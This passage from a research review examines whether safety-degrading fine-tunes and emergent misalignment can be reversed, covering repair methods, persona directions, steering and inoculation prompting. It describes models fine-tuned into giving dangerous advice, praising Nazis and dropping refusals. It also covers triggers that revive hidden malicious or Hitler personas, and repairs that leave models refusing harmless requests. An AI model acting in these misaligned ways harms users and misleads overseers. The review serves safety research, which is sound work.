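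| SafeDelta | 98 / 37 | 98 / 69 | 98 / 2 | 100 / 44 | 100 / 61 | 100 / 78 |
| SPF | 20 / 45 | 20 / 67 | 15 / 29 | 3 / 49 | 5 / 74 | 4 / 56 |
| OneShot | 47 / 47 | 35 / 75 | 33 / 40 | 24 / 49 | 7 / 77 | 40 / 58 |
| TRACE | 100 / 47 | 98 / 77 | 100 / 40 | 98 / 50 | 94 / 78 | 100 / 57 |

The projection methods made Llama much safer but much worse at its tasks. SafeLoRA reduced its summary score from 47 to 8, and SafeDelta reduced its maths score from 40 to 2. Li and colleagues suggest that training on harmful and useful data together produces a larger weight change, so SafeDelta suppresses more of it, including what the model learned about the task. The results for Qwen were less consistent. SafeLoRA didn't lower any of its task scores, while SafeDelta lowered two and raised the third.

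RESTA and EnchTable preserved the task scores but left Llama almost as unsafe as before. TRACE made at least 94% of each model's responses safe and changed the task scores by at most 1.7 points.

Zhou and colleagues found the reverse for RESTA, which restored a good part of the refusals in their tests but badly damaged the task. The strength of the repair may explain the difference. Li and colleagues also varied RESTA's strength on one model trained only on harmful data and another trained only on dialogue summaries. As the strength rose, the first model's safety rate went from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second model's task score fell from 50.4 to 6.3. The choice of what to add mattered much more than the rule for adding it, since replacing RESTA's vector with TRACE's patch gave 97.8% safety with a task score of 46.3.

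The results for OneShot are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues report full recovery for Llama-3.1-8B on all three tasks with mixed data, whereas Li and colleagues measured safety rates of only 33% to 47%. Li and colleagues mixed in more harmful examples, but Zhang and colleagues also report full recovery after fine-tunes with even more. The two teams used different harmful requests and different classifiers, which may account for some of the gap. Methods also often work better when their designers run them, and Li and colleagues designed TRACE.

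### What the models had learned

The maths scores are poor evidence that a model retained what it learned, because the fine-tune seems to have made Llama worse at maths. Zhang and colleagues measured 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B before any fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues' fine-tuned version scored 40% on the same test. Li and colleagues suspect something similar in Qwen, whose maths score rose from 59 to 78 after SafeDelta's repair. The fine-tune may have damaged an existing ability that the repair partly restored. If so, a high score after the repair can mean the model has lost what the fine-tune taught it.

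The medical case study by Seth and colleagues has a similar problem. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor–patient consultations, then tried several repairs. MedMCQA is a multiple-choice medical exam.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Safety vector at 0.2 strength | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| RESTA at 0.3 strength | 60.0% | 46.5% |
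| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge, which averages weights only in layers where the fine-tune conflicts with the safety directions, restored about half of the lost refusals without lowering the exam score. But the consultations had taught the model a helpful way of talking to patients without improving its exam score, and Seth and colleagues did not measure how much of that manner the model kept.

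A repair can also make the disposition worse. In a separate run, a safety vector at full strength lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

All of these tests measure either skills, such as writing SQL, or medical knowledge that the model had before the fine-tune. None measures whether a model keeps new facts, as TOFU does with facts about invented authors. TRACE's small effect on task scores is encouraging, but those scores cover narrow abilities such as summarising a dialogue, and a person who had learned a trade and made friends would have more than that to lose.

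### Old refusals or new ones

A model can refuse again without having returned to its earlier state. Suppose a user's fine-tune adds a useful change *u* and a harmful change *h* to the original weights θ. With TRACE's patch *p*, the result is

θ + *u* + *h* + *p*

To cancel the harmful change *h*, the patch *p* would have to equal −*h*. But *h* differs from user to user, and every user gets the same *p*. The patch therefore probably works by overpowering the harmful change, which Li and colleagues conjecture it must do. If so, *h* is still in the weights, and the harmful behaviour might return.

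The training data may also have taught the model a new way of refusing. Li and colleagues paired every harmful request with the same short apology, whereas the original model may have explained its refusals or suggested a safer alternative. They acknowledge that they aimed to recover behaviour on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, not the original model's judgement about ambiguous ones.

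Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, offer more direct evidence that a repair can fail to restore the model's original character. They found a direction that separates the original model's internal responses to harmful and harmless prompts, then built a small adapter that strengthens the model's output along that direction. They tested the adapter on fine-tuned models published by others, and also measured refusals of harmless requests.

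| Model | Safety score on harmful requests | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 55.8 | 27.4% |
| Average of 8 fine-tuned versions | 50.9 | 30.0% |
| The same versions with the adapter | 59.3 | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 64.0 | 46.4% |
| Average of 4 fine-tuned versions | 64.7 | 26.3% |
| The same versions with the adapter | 68.2 | 24.4% |

The Llama versions ended up safer than the original. Fine-tuning had not made the Qwen versions less safe on average, but it had made them refuse many more harmless requests. The adapter made them refuse even more, which moved them further from the original on both measures. These differences are small, and the scoring was noisy. The three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22% of them. Still, an adapter that only strengthens refusals cannot correct a model that already refuses too much.

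Other repairs overshoot by much more. One SafeTune method, which trains a model away from harmful answers, raised Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, above its original 78.1%.

Averaging and projection come closer to reversing the fine-tune because they remove some of its changes, but removing those changes can also destroy the new skill. *HyperSafe* (2026) instead attaches a separate network that rates the safety of each prompt. It leaves the fine-tuned weights untouched, which preserves the skill along with everything else the fine-tune changed.

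### From refusals to character

Refusing harmful requests is also only one narrow disposition. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned another model on 1,035 loan decisions. It then refused slightly fewer harmful requests, but became much more likely to justify decisions by citing protected attributes such as sex or religion.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Answers citing protected attributes |
|---|---|---|
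| Original | 91.5% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| Repaired weights | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Repaired weights, with steering | 97.5% | 83.3% |

Repairing the weights more than restored the refusals but undid only 14% of the increase in biased answers. Steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it generates text, brought that share to 43%.

Refusals may also be unusually easy to separate from a task, because they mostly concern requests that have nothing to do with it. Zhang and colleagues make use of this when they choose their single training example. They look for the one that minimises the sum of two differences:

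difference from the original model on harmful requests + difference from the fine-tuned model on task requests

This is almost a definition of partial reversion. The method works for refusals because a model trained to write SQL can answer SQL questions as the fine-tuned model would and dangerous questions as the original would. In principle, a developer could target another unwanted disposition by replacing the harmful requests with prompts that bring it out.

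With the accurate but fawning medical consultations, however, every question belongs to both groups. The developer would need example answers that use the new medical knowledge without flattering the patient. Neither model writes such answers by itself, because the original lacks the knowledge and the fine-tuned model flatters.

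## Separating a broad change of character from the narrow lesson that caused it

Emergent misalignment is a version of case C that is easier to measure than the fawning medical consultations. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer also changes its character far outside that subject. Researchers can score the narrow lesson with questions from the training subject, and the broad disposition with questions about anything else.

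Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect on answers to ordinary questions, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. So the insecure code changed the model's character only when the assistant seemed to be harming an unsuspecting user.

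The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After being fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). In the usual test, a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is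 at least 50. Gibberish never counts as misaligned, so researchers need to report coherence as well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate can also shift substantially when different judges score the same answers.

The narrow lesson in these experiments is a bad habit, such as giving reckless medical advice, rather than knowledge anyone would want to keep. It can stand in for later learning only because the same fine-tune taught both it and the disposition. Because the lesson and the disposition are both bad, they may also be harder to separate than a tendency to flatter and knowledge of tax law.

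### Diluting the fine-tune

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested what averaging does to the two behaviours. They started with public LoRA adapters that had learned bad medical advice or risky financial advice and had made their models broadly misaligned. They mixed each one with a second adapter, scaled to the same size:

mixed change = (1 − λ) × harmful adapter + λ × second adapter

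Without an adapter, the models scored zero on both kinds of misalignment, so dividing the rate after mixing by the rate before gives the fraction retained. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained in Qwen2.5-14B after the medical fine-tune. Where the second adapter was also misaligned, the percentages give the mixture's rate as a share of a weighted average of the two original rates.

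| λ | Second adapter harmless | Second adapter also broadly misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 95% |

Mixing in a harmless second adapter removed the broad disposition before the narrow lesson. At λ = 0.4, the model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four harmful adapters and seven mixing weights, the narrow behaviour persisted significantly more than the broad one in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly less in none.

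The disposition shrank faster than the lesson, as it should in a partial reversion, but removing 90% of the disposition also removed 63% of the lesson. A milder mixture with a random adapter, at λ = 0.25, removed 62% of the disposition and kept 67% of the lesson. For the financial adapter on the same model, that mixture left 87% of the disposition and 88% of the lesson, so it did not separate the two. Averaging worked far better on the refusals of Llama-3-8B, where it undid nearly all the damage and kept the whole gain in the medical score.

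As with interpolation, the order in which dilution removes behaviours may depend on how far training pushed each one past the point where answers change. Fine-tuning directly trained the model to give bad answers to medical questions, and its bad answers to other questions were a side effect. An employer who edits a mind's character on purpose trains the disposition directly, and what the mind learns along the way is the side effect, so dilution might remove the knowledge first.

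Zhou and Rodolà also kept random subsets of the entries in the harmful adapter's weight change and set the rest to zero. With 75% of the entries, Qwen retained 67% of the narrow behaviour and 48% of the broad one. They conclude that the adapter stores the narrow behaviour more redundantly. Both behaviours depend mostly on the largest entries, since keeping the largest quarter preserved 86% of the narrow behaviour and 74% of the broad one, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. A developer therefore can't isolate the broad disposition by selecting entries by size.

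More sophisticated merging rules did not help much either. Rules that trim entries and resolve conflicts between adapters removed more of both behaviours. One of them left 55% of the broad behaviour and 73% of the narrow one at λ = 0.1, while a gentler rule left 56% and 76% at λ = 0.2.

Averaging may not remove a disposition, as the last column of the table shows. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical and financial adapters, the broad misalignment hardly declined, because both adapters produced it. Averaging could fail in the same way for a model later trained on records of its own conversations, since those records would teach it the edited character again.

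Another experiment tested an ability that appears only when one network learns two tasks together. The adapters answer questions about another model's internal activity. One adapter, trained on two such tasks, could extract a secret word from a model trained to conceal it 23.7% of the time. Adapters trained on one task each managed at most 9.5%, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. Keeping training stages separate makes it possible to remove one later, but the combined network may lack abilities that joint training would have given it.

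### A character the network could already play

Dilution shrinks every change made by fine-tuning. To edit more selectively, researchers would need to find the disposition, and they have looked for it in the network's internal activity. As a language model processes each word, every layer passes on a list of several thousand numbers. A persona direction is a pattern in these numbers that grows stronger when the model writes as a certain kind of character.

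Wang and colleagues found such a pattern in GPT-4o by comparing its activity before and after the bad fine-tunes. It presumably responds to texts by morally dubious characters, and they named it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. But the fine-tunes also weakened other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of these realigned the models, although many of them caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model. Removing the bad character may therefore not fully restore the old one.

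Nadaf found persona directions before any bad fine-tuning. The method runs the same answer through an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Since the answer is identical, the difference in the model's activity reflects who is supposed to be speaking. The directions for four unrelated subjects overlapped by about 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions. Adding them to the untouched model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

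In Nadaf's explanation, language models represent what sort of author is writing, because authors who are careless about one subject are often careless about others. Bad medical advice suggests a reckless author, so training on it shifts the character behind every answer. This would also explain why training on insecure code written for a security course did little harm, since a decent author might write such code.

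If this is right, the fine-tune selects a character the network could already play, and the old character may still be available. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. However, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that rapid realignment in their own experiments largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Dubiński and colleagues gave a misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 harmless examples, after which it behaved well on ordinary questions. But when a prompt told it to format its answers like computer code, 0.41% of them were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt.

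If this explanation is right, the character existed before the fine-tune, so subtracting the fine-tune's changes along the character's direction may remove very little of it.

### Removing the direction after training

Nadaf tried three ways of editing the disposition out of the weights, and none worked. The first was meant to separate a standing disposition to be reckless from the ability to portray a reckless character when asked. Removing what was left of the disposition damaged that ability at least as much as it reduced broad misalignment. This test was statistically the weakest of the three.

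The second edit is closest to the negation described earlier. Nadaf took three publicly available misaligned models and subtracted only the part of each weight change that lay along the persona directions. That part was 0.3% of the total weight change, and removing it did not reduce the broad misalignment.

Results from a larger model suggest why the share is so small. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured how much of an adapter's weight change pointed along a persona direction after training on insecure code. The direction accounted for only about 0.07% of the squared size of the change, even though this was 3.7 times what they would expect by chance, because a random direction in a space of 5,120 dimensions accounts for about 0.02%.

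A weight change can strongly affect activity along a direction without itself pointing in that direction. Suppose a late layer already turns a certain signal into reckless answers, and fine-tuning makes an early layer send more of that signal. The late layer's weights have not changed, so there is nothing there to subtract. The early layer's change points along the signal, not the persona direction, so an edit aimed at the persona direction leaves it in place.

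The third edit prevented certain layers from writing directly along the persona directions. To find out whether this had removed the disposition or only suppressed it, Nadaf used a relapse test:

1. Add the persona directions back to the network's activity while it runs, in increasing doses.
2. Record the dose at which misaligned answers become clearly more likely.
3. Compare this with the dose that the unedited model needs.

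The edited model relapsed at a dose of 0.15, the same as the unedited model, though a successful edit should have raised the dose needed. Its response to further increases was also about 21% steeper. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what emerged lay in the directions that the edit had supposedly cleared.

The relapse test is demanding for a reversion, perhaps too demanding. When Nadaf added the persona directions to a model that had never had a bad fine-tune, it also became misaligned, so even a full rollback would leave some susceptibility. Someone who wants the old character back needs a model as hard to misalign as the old checkpoint, so the fairest test would compare the doses of the persona directions needed to misalign each.

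The failed edits also tested only one way of translating persona directions into weights. Nadaf reports that this translation overlaps with the actual misalignment direction no more than chance would predict. The fine-tunes concentrated their changes about a hundredfold in a different set of weight directions, which Nadaf never edited after training. All of these results come from adapters on one model and measure how likely it was to produce prepared good and bad answers. Nobody judged answers that the edited models wrote freely.

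In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different translation. Their edit lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score for evil answers from 95 to 0.5 out of 100 and left its general knowledge unchanged. But the unedited model had the same weights as an ordinary Llama, which scores zero by default, so prompts presumably elicited the evil answers. The experiment shows that a weight edit can make a model resist such prompts, but it doesn't show that one can undo a fine-tune.

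Removing the direction while the model runs, without changing any weights, partly worked. In Nadaf's model it cut broad misalignment by 36%, with a wide margin of error (17% to 52%), while removing random directions had no effect. Drake and Eberstadt did better with a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned bad medical advice. Removing its persona direction in a few layers lowered misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, and removing it in every layer lowered them to 3% but made the model less coherent.

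The source of the direction probably matters. Drake and Eberstadt took theirs from the misaligned model's own answers, whereas Nadaf's came from the model before fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt also tried removing a direction built from an ordinary model, but this did not help. The misaligned model still gave bad answers 27% of the time, compared with 10% when they removed its own direction in the same run. A direction taken from another bad fine-tune also failed. Someone who wants to suppress an edited character this way should therefore collect examples of how the edited model behaves.

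An intervention of this kind does not change a digital mind's stored weights, including whatever they hold of the mind's later learning. The mind's keeper can switch it off if it turns out to interfere with that learning. However, it has to run for as long as the mind does, and in these experiments it left between half and two thirds of the disposition in place, except when it also made the model less coherent.

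### Blocking the character during training

Stopping a disposition from forming is easier than removing it later. Both teams removed persona directions from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning, so that training could not use them. The table compares these experiments with ordinary fine-tuning or, for the larger model, with fine-tuning that removed a random direction. The second row shows an experiment in which Nadaf blocked only the weight updates that would have written along the persona directions.

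| What the researchers blocked | Model and lesson | Broad misalignment | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona directions in the activity | 14 billion weights, bad advice | from 27.7% to 0.0% | from 90% to 0% |
| The same directions in the weight updates | 14 billion weights, bad advice | from 26.7% to 26.6% | from 90% to 82% |
| One persona direction in the activity | 32 billion weights, insecure code | from 5.1% to 2.0% | from 10.4% to 8.0% |

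Nadaf's first result shows the most complete prevention in the table, but the test detected no learning from the fine-tune. Drake and Eberstadt removed about 60% of the broad misalignment and kept about three quarters of the narrow behaviour. They repeated the experiment with three separate training runs and got a clear reduction each time.

The difference in lessons probably explains much of this contrast. Giving reckless advice about one subject is already a small part of a reckless character, so a network that cannot represent such a character may be unable to learn to give that advice. Insecure code is a technical pattern, which a network can learn without being reckless about anything else. Tax law should be more like the code in this respect, but a nurse's bedside manner might not be, because it is partly a matter of character.

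The two teams also measured the narrow lesson differently. Nadaf scored the bad advice on the same alignment scale as the broad misalignment, so anything that raised alignment everywhere would automatically lower the narrow score. Drake and Eberstadt checked whether the code was insecure, which is a separate question from whether the model's other answers were malicious. Nadaf also removed several directions at once and acknowledges that this may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, not just its disposition to act like one.

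Steering away from the persona during training, a seemingly milder version of the same idea, made the models more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction from the activity at each step of a fine-tune on bad medical advice, then tested the model without the subtraction. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the model with 32 billion weights, and from about 24% to 50% in one with 7 billion. Each figure averages three training runs, and subtracting a random direction did not increase misalignment in any run.

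Suppose, for example, that a network imitates the bad advice best when its activity along the persona direction is 3.

- **Ordinary training** teaches the weights to produce 3.
- **Removing the direction** fixes the activity at 0 whatever the weights do, so training has no reason to push them that way.
- **Subtracting 4** means that the weights must produce 7 to reach 3. When the subtraction ends, the activity is 7.
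- **Adding 3** supplies all that the examples require, so the weights can stay at 0. When the addition ends, the activity is 0.

This is the same compensation that makes case B difficult. Drake and Eberstadt explain their result similarly. They point out that steering away is the mirror image of a method by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who add the unwanted trait during training to stop the weights from acquiring it.

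### Adapters and full fine-tuning

The fine-tuning method can determine whether the broad disposition forms at all. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with a rank-32 adapter and with full fine-tuning. When they asked general questions, 3.4% of the adapter-trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned model, which is about the rate after training on secure code.

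The size of the adapter mattered too. At rank 1, the model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and wrote insecure code 1.4% of the time. At rank 64, the figures were 1.3% and 5.4%, so the model with the larger adapter learned more of the narrow lesson and changed less in character. These figures come from one training run per rank, and the larger adapters also fitted the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause.

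Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the flaws in the code one by one. Playing a malicious character, which the network can already do, makes insecure code more likely and takes little capacity. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn a solution specific to insecure code, so it doesn't need the character. In support of this, they found that moving towards the persona direction reduced the training loss at the start of training, but made almost no difference once full fine-tuning had finished.

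The fully fine-tuned network learned the narrow lesson with hardly any of the broad disposition. This is encouraging because it shows that the two can be separated in principle, at least for this lesson. But the result is awkward for anyone planning a reversion, because adapters are the easiest kind of change to detach and here they were more likely to change the network's character.

The finding doesn't extend to bad medical advice, which produced broad misalignment in about 25% of answers with an adapter and 22% with full fine-tuning. Smaller Qwen models also didn't show the effect of rank. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tune and found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and was better aligned on other questions. Changing how a network trains may not be enough to separate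 some lessons from the broad change of character they cause.

### Supplying the character from outside

Inoculation prompting is a counterpart to the example of adding 3 during training, but it needs no access to the network's activity. It adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves the instruction out after training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

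This is a small example of case C, since every sentence shows two habits and only one is wanted. Tan and colleagues think inoculation works because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training does little to change the weights to produce it. The separation wasn't perfect in GPT-4.1, where inoculating against Spanish also weakened the use of capitals. A smaller Qwen model showed no such loss.

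They used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the broad misalignment from three datasets, and the models still showed the narrow behaviours when the instruction was absent. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* describes a similar result in three models with 6.9 billion weights, where misaligned answers fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Anthropic has used the method in training its Claude models, and Dubiński and colleagues cite the company's finding that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%.

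The wording of the instruction affects whether the narrow lesson survives. Drake and Eberstadt used an instruction that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero, but the share of the model's coherent code that was insecure also fell, from about 28% to 10%. Their instruction accounted for the narrow lesson, whereas Tan and colleagues' accounted only for the malice. A developer who wants to keep the lesson should therefore describe only the unwanted disposition in the instruction.

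Inoculation can also leave the disposition in the model, where a trigger can bring it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". It gave misaligned answers, while the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

A more extreme test used a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, the rate fell to 1% or less in most training runs, but it rose to nearly 100% when the training instruction was restored. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", sometimes brought the persona back. With a differently worded inoculation, far fewer prompts did so. *Hidden-State Similarity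 Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains this by showing that the prompts that best revive the behaviour produce internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's.

Two changes to the training data weakened the triggers. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, the inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after ordinary training and 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning, which often explained why the model was giving a wrong answer on purpose.

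A company with thousands of accurate but fawning consultations could apply the same method. It would put an instruction such as "You flatter every patient" before each one, fine-tune the model on them, and deploy it without the instruction. The model might then learn the medicine and keep most of its old manner. But the company would have to do this during the fine-tune that teaches the medicine, because the method does nothing for a network that has already learned both the medicine and the flattery. It would also have to test the model on patients' requests for reassurance or praise, which might resemble the training instruction closely enough to bring the flattery back.

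## Whether facts and dispositions occupy different weights

If a network stored facts in some weights and dispositions in others, a developer could restore the disposition weights from the old checkpoint and leave the rest alone. Researchers have looked for this division by comparing how training on different material changes the weights, by training only some layers, and by switching off small groups of weights.

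### Arbitrary facts and a reasoning skill

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, found the clearest sign of a division. Facts and reasoning are hard to tell apart in ordinary text, because a model can often work out a fact it never memorised. So they invented facts that a model can only guess unless it has memorised them. Each of the 25 facts is a lookup table that assigns a random digit to each of the 100 pairs of digits. A question names a table and gives two four-digit numbers. With table 3, for example, 1234 and 5678 give 9025, because the table assigns 9 to the pair 1 and 5, 0 to the pair 2 and 6, and so on.

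The skill is to combine several lookups in the right order. In a chain, such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, each lookup uses the result of the one before. In a tree, such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the model has to finish one branch, work through another, then return to the first result and combine the two. Tang and Yang first taught a model 20 tables and how to work through chains. They then taught one copy of this model the other five tables and another copy to solve trees built from the original 20. Each copy learned by matching the probabilities that a teacher model gave to possible answers.

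Across three models, the cosine similarity between the weight changes from fact training and those from skill training was between 0.004 and 0.046, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Teaching the same skill with two different loss functions produced changes with a similarity of 0.64 to 0.82, so the measure can detect similar changes. In Qwen3-4B, the changes from fact training grew towards the output and peaked in the last layer, while those from skill training peaked in layers 3 and 11.

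The model's answers showed the same split. One version of the fact training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the new tables from 0.1% to 54% but did not improve its accuracy on trees. Skill training raised its accuracy on unfamiliar trees from 1.8% to 77% but left its accuracy on the new tables at 0.1%.

The division between layers is only a matter of degree, though. In the first quarter of the network, fact training changed the weights about as much as skill training did, so restoring those layers would undo part of both. Part of the comparison also relies on fact training that largely failed. With one of the loss functions, Qwen3-4B answered only 11% of questions about the new tables correctly. Tang and Yang did not try to subtract either change from a model that had learned both.

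Solving trees is also a skill rather than a disposition. A model can learn it without changing how it answers a question about tax, but learning to flatter may change that answer. The definition of weight disentanglement rules out this overlap in inputs. Tang and Yang separated two kinds of knowledge, so their result is only indirect evidence about dispositions.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that freezing selected parts of a network lets a developer teach it the format and style of question answering while it learns few of the facts in the training data. Format and style are closer to dispositions than to facts. To protect a network's existing character, a developer would have to do the reverse and add facts without changing how the network answers.

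### Conflicting maps of the layers

Other researchers reverse Tang and Yang's placement of facts and reasoning. Yang (2025) examined 15 language models in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* and concluded that knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing middle or deep layers sharply reduced accuracy on school maths. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews work that locates facts in lower and middle layers, in the feed-forward parts that process each word separately, but it treats the division as a hypothesis to test rather than a strict map.

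These findings may not contradict each other, because the methods differ. Tang and Yang measured how much training changed the weights in each layer, whereas removing a layer shows how much an existing ability depends on it. Fine-tuning may store new facts near the output even if pre-training stored older ones in earlier layers, so the location of a model's older knowledge is a poor guide to where fine-tuning stores new facts.

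### Training only the last layers

The choice of layers does affect how far a bad habit spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then counted unsafe answers on the trained subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. When they trained all the layers, the two rates followed a simple rule:

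Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Changing the learning rate, training length or adapter rank mostly moved models along the same line. Models that gave fewer unsafe answers on other subjects had usually also learned less of the original lesson.

Training only three layers changed the slope β. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, β was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice on home repairs 10% of the time when its medical rate is 50%. Raising the medical rate to 84% would raise the home-repair rate to about 26% with a slope of 0.63 and 18% with a slope of 0.37.

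Mukherjee and colleagues also compared runs that had learned the trained behavior about equally well. When both runs gave unsafe answers on the trained subject at least half the time, training the last layers led to fewer unsafe answers on other subjects in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. Across all the matched runs, many of which had learned little, the median difference was only 2 points.

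By contrast, a model that learned to be sycophantic about law or medicine became about equally sycophantic on other subjects, whichever layers had learned it. So a company whose model was sycophantic in medical consultations could not count on this method to keep the sycophancy out of other conversations.

The method may also limit useful learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model on reading comprehension, its improvements carried over less to unfamiliar kinds of text if they trained only the last layers. Training late layers may make anything a model learns generalize less, in which case the experiments don't show that early layers store dispositions. The researchers also couldn't use steering to find the best layers to train. Steering produced the most unsafe advice in the middle layers and did not reproduce the effect of depth.

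### Perpendicular changes with the same effect

Perpendicular weight changes can have the same effect on a network's output. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, 2 and then 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. Raising the first weight to 4 gives 12, and so does raising the second to 6. These changes, (2, 0) and (0, 3), are perpendicular. They also interact, since each alone adds 6 to the output but both together add 18, giving 24.

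Adapters can learn the same disposition even when their weights are nearly orthogonal. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained 150 adapters for one Llama model, each on a single Wikipedia article with questions and answers about it. The average cosine similarity between adapters was 0.0066, yet all of them had learned to pick out answers from whatever text the prompt contains. With an article in the prompt, an adapter trained on a different article gave 82% of the improvement that the article's own adapter gave. When the model had to complete a fact about the article from memory, the other adapter gave only 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

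Pulici and colleagues point out that adapters trained on an identical signal can look almost perpendicular simply because they start from different random numbers. A derivation in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, adapters for the same task can also be nearly perpendicular when they are trained on different base models.

Merging these adapters mostly preserved the habit of reading from the prompt but lost most of the remembered facts, the opposite of what a partial reversion should do. A merger of 16 or more adapters kept 87–89% of the improvement in reading from the prompt but only 12–16% of the improvement in remembered facts, with wide margins of error. This is probably because each article's facts came from one adapter and weakened as its share of the merger shrank, while all the adapters contributed to the reading habit. Broad misalignment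 likewise survived merging when both adapters produced it. A single adapter trained on all the articles together recovered 94% of the improvement in remembered facts, so one adapter had enough capacity for them.

Deliberately making changes perpendicular has had mixed results. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined pairs of adapters for an image generator, each of which had learned one object. They made the adapters' contributions exactly perpendicular by never letting both write to the same entry, and compared this with dropping entries at random without that rule. Five people judged which images showed both objects better, and they chose the perpendicular version 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. In image classifiers, however, Liu and colleagues found that OrthoReg's push towards perpendicular changes improved task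 arithmetic in every setting except one. The exception was fine-tuning only the feed-forward layers, where much research on language models locates facts. There, OrthoReg slightly hurt smaller models.

Writing style is a better stand-in for character than solving trees, since it affects whatever an author writes about. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, tried to separate it from content while training a model to recognise authors:

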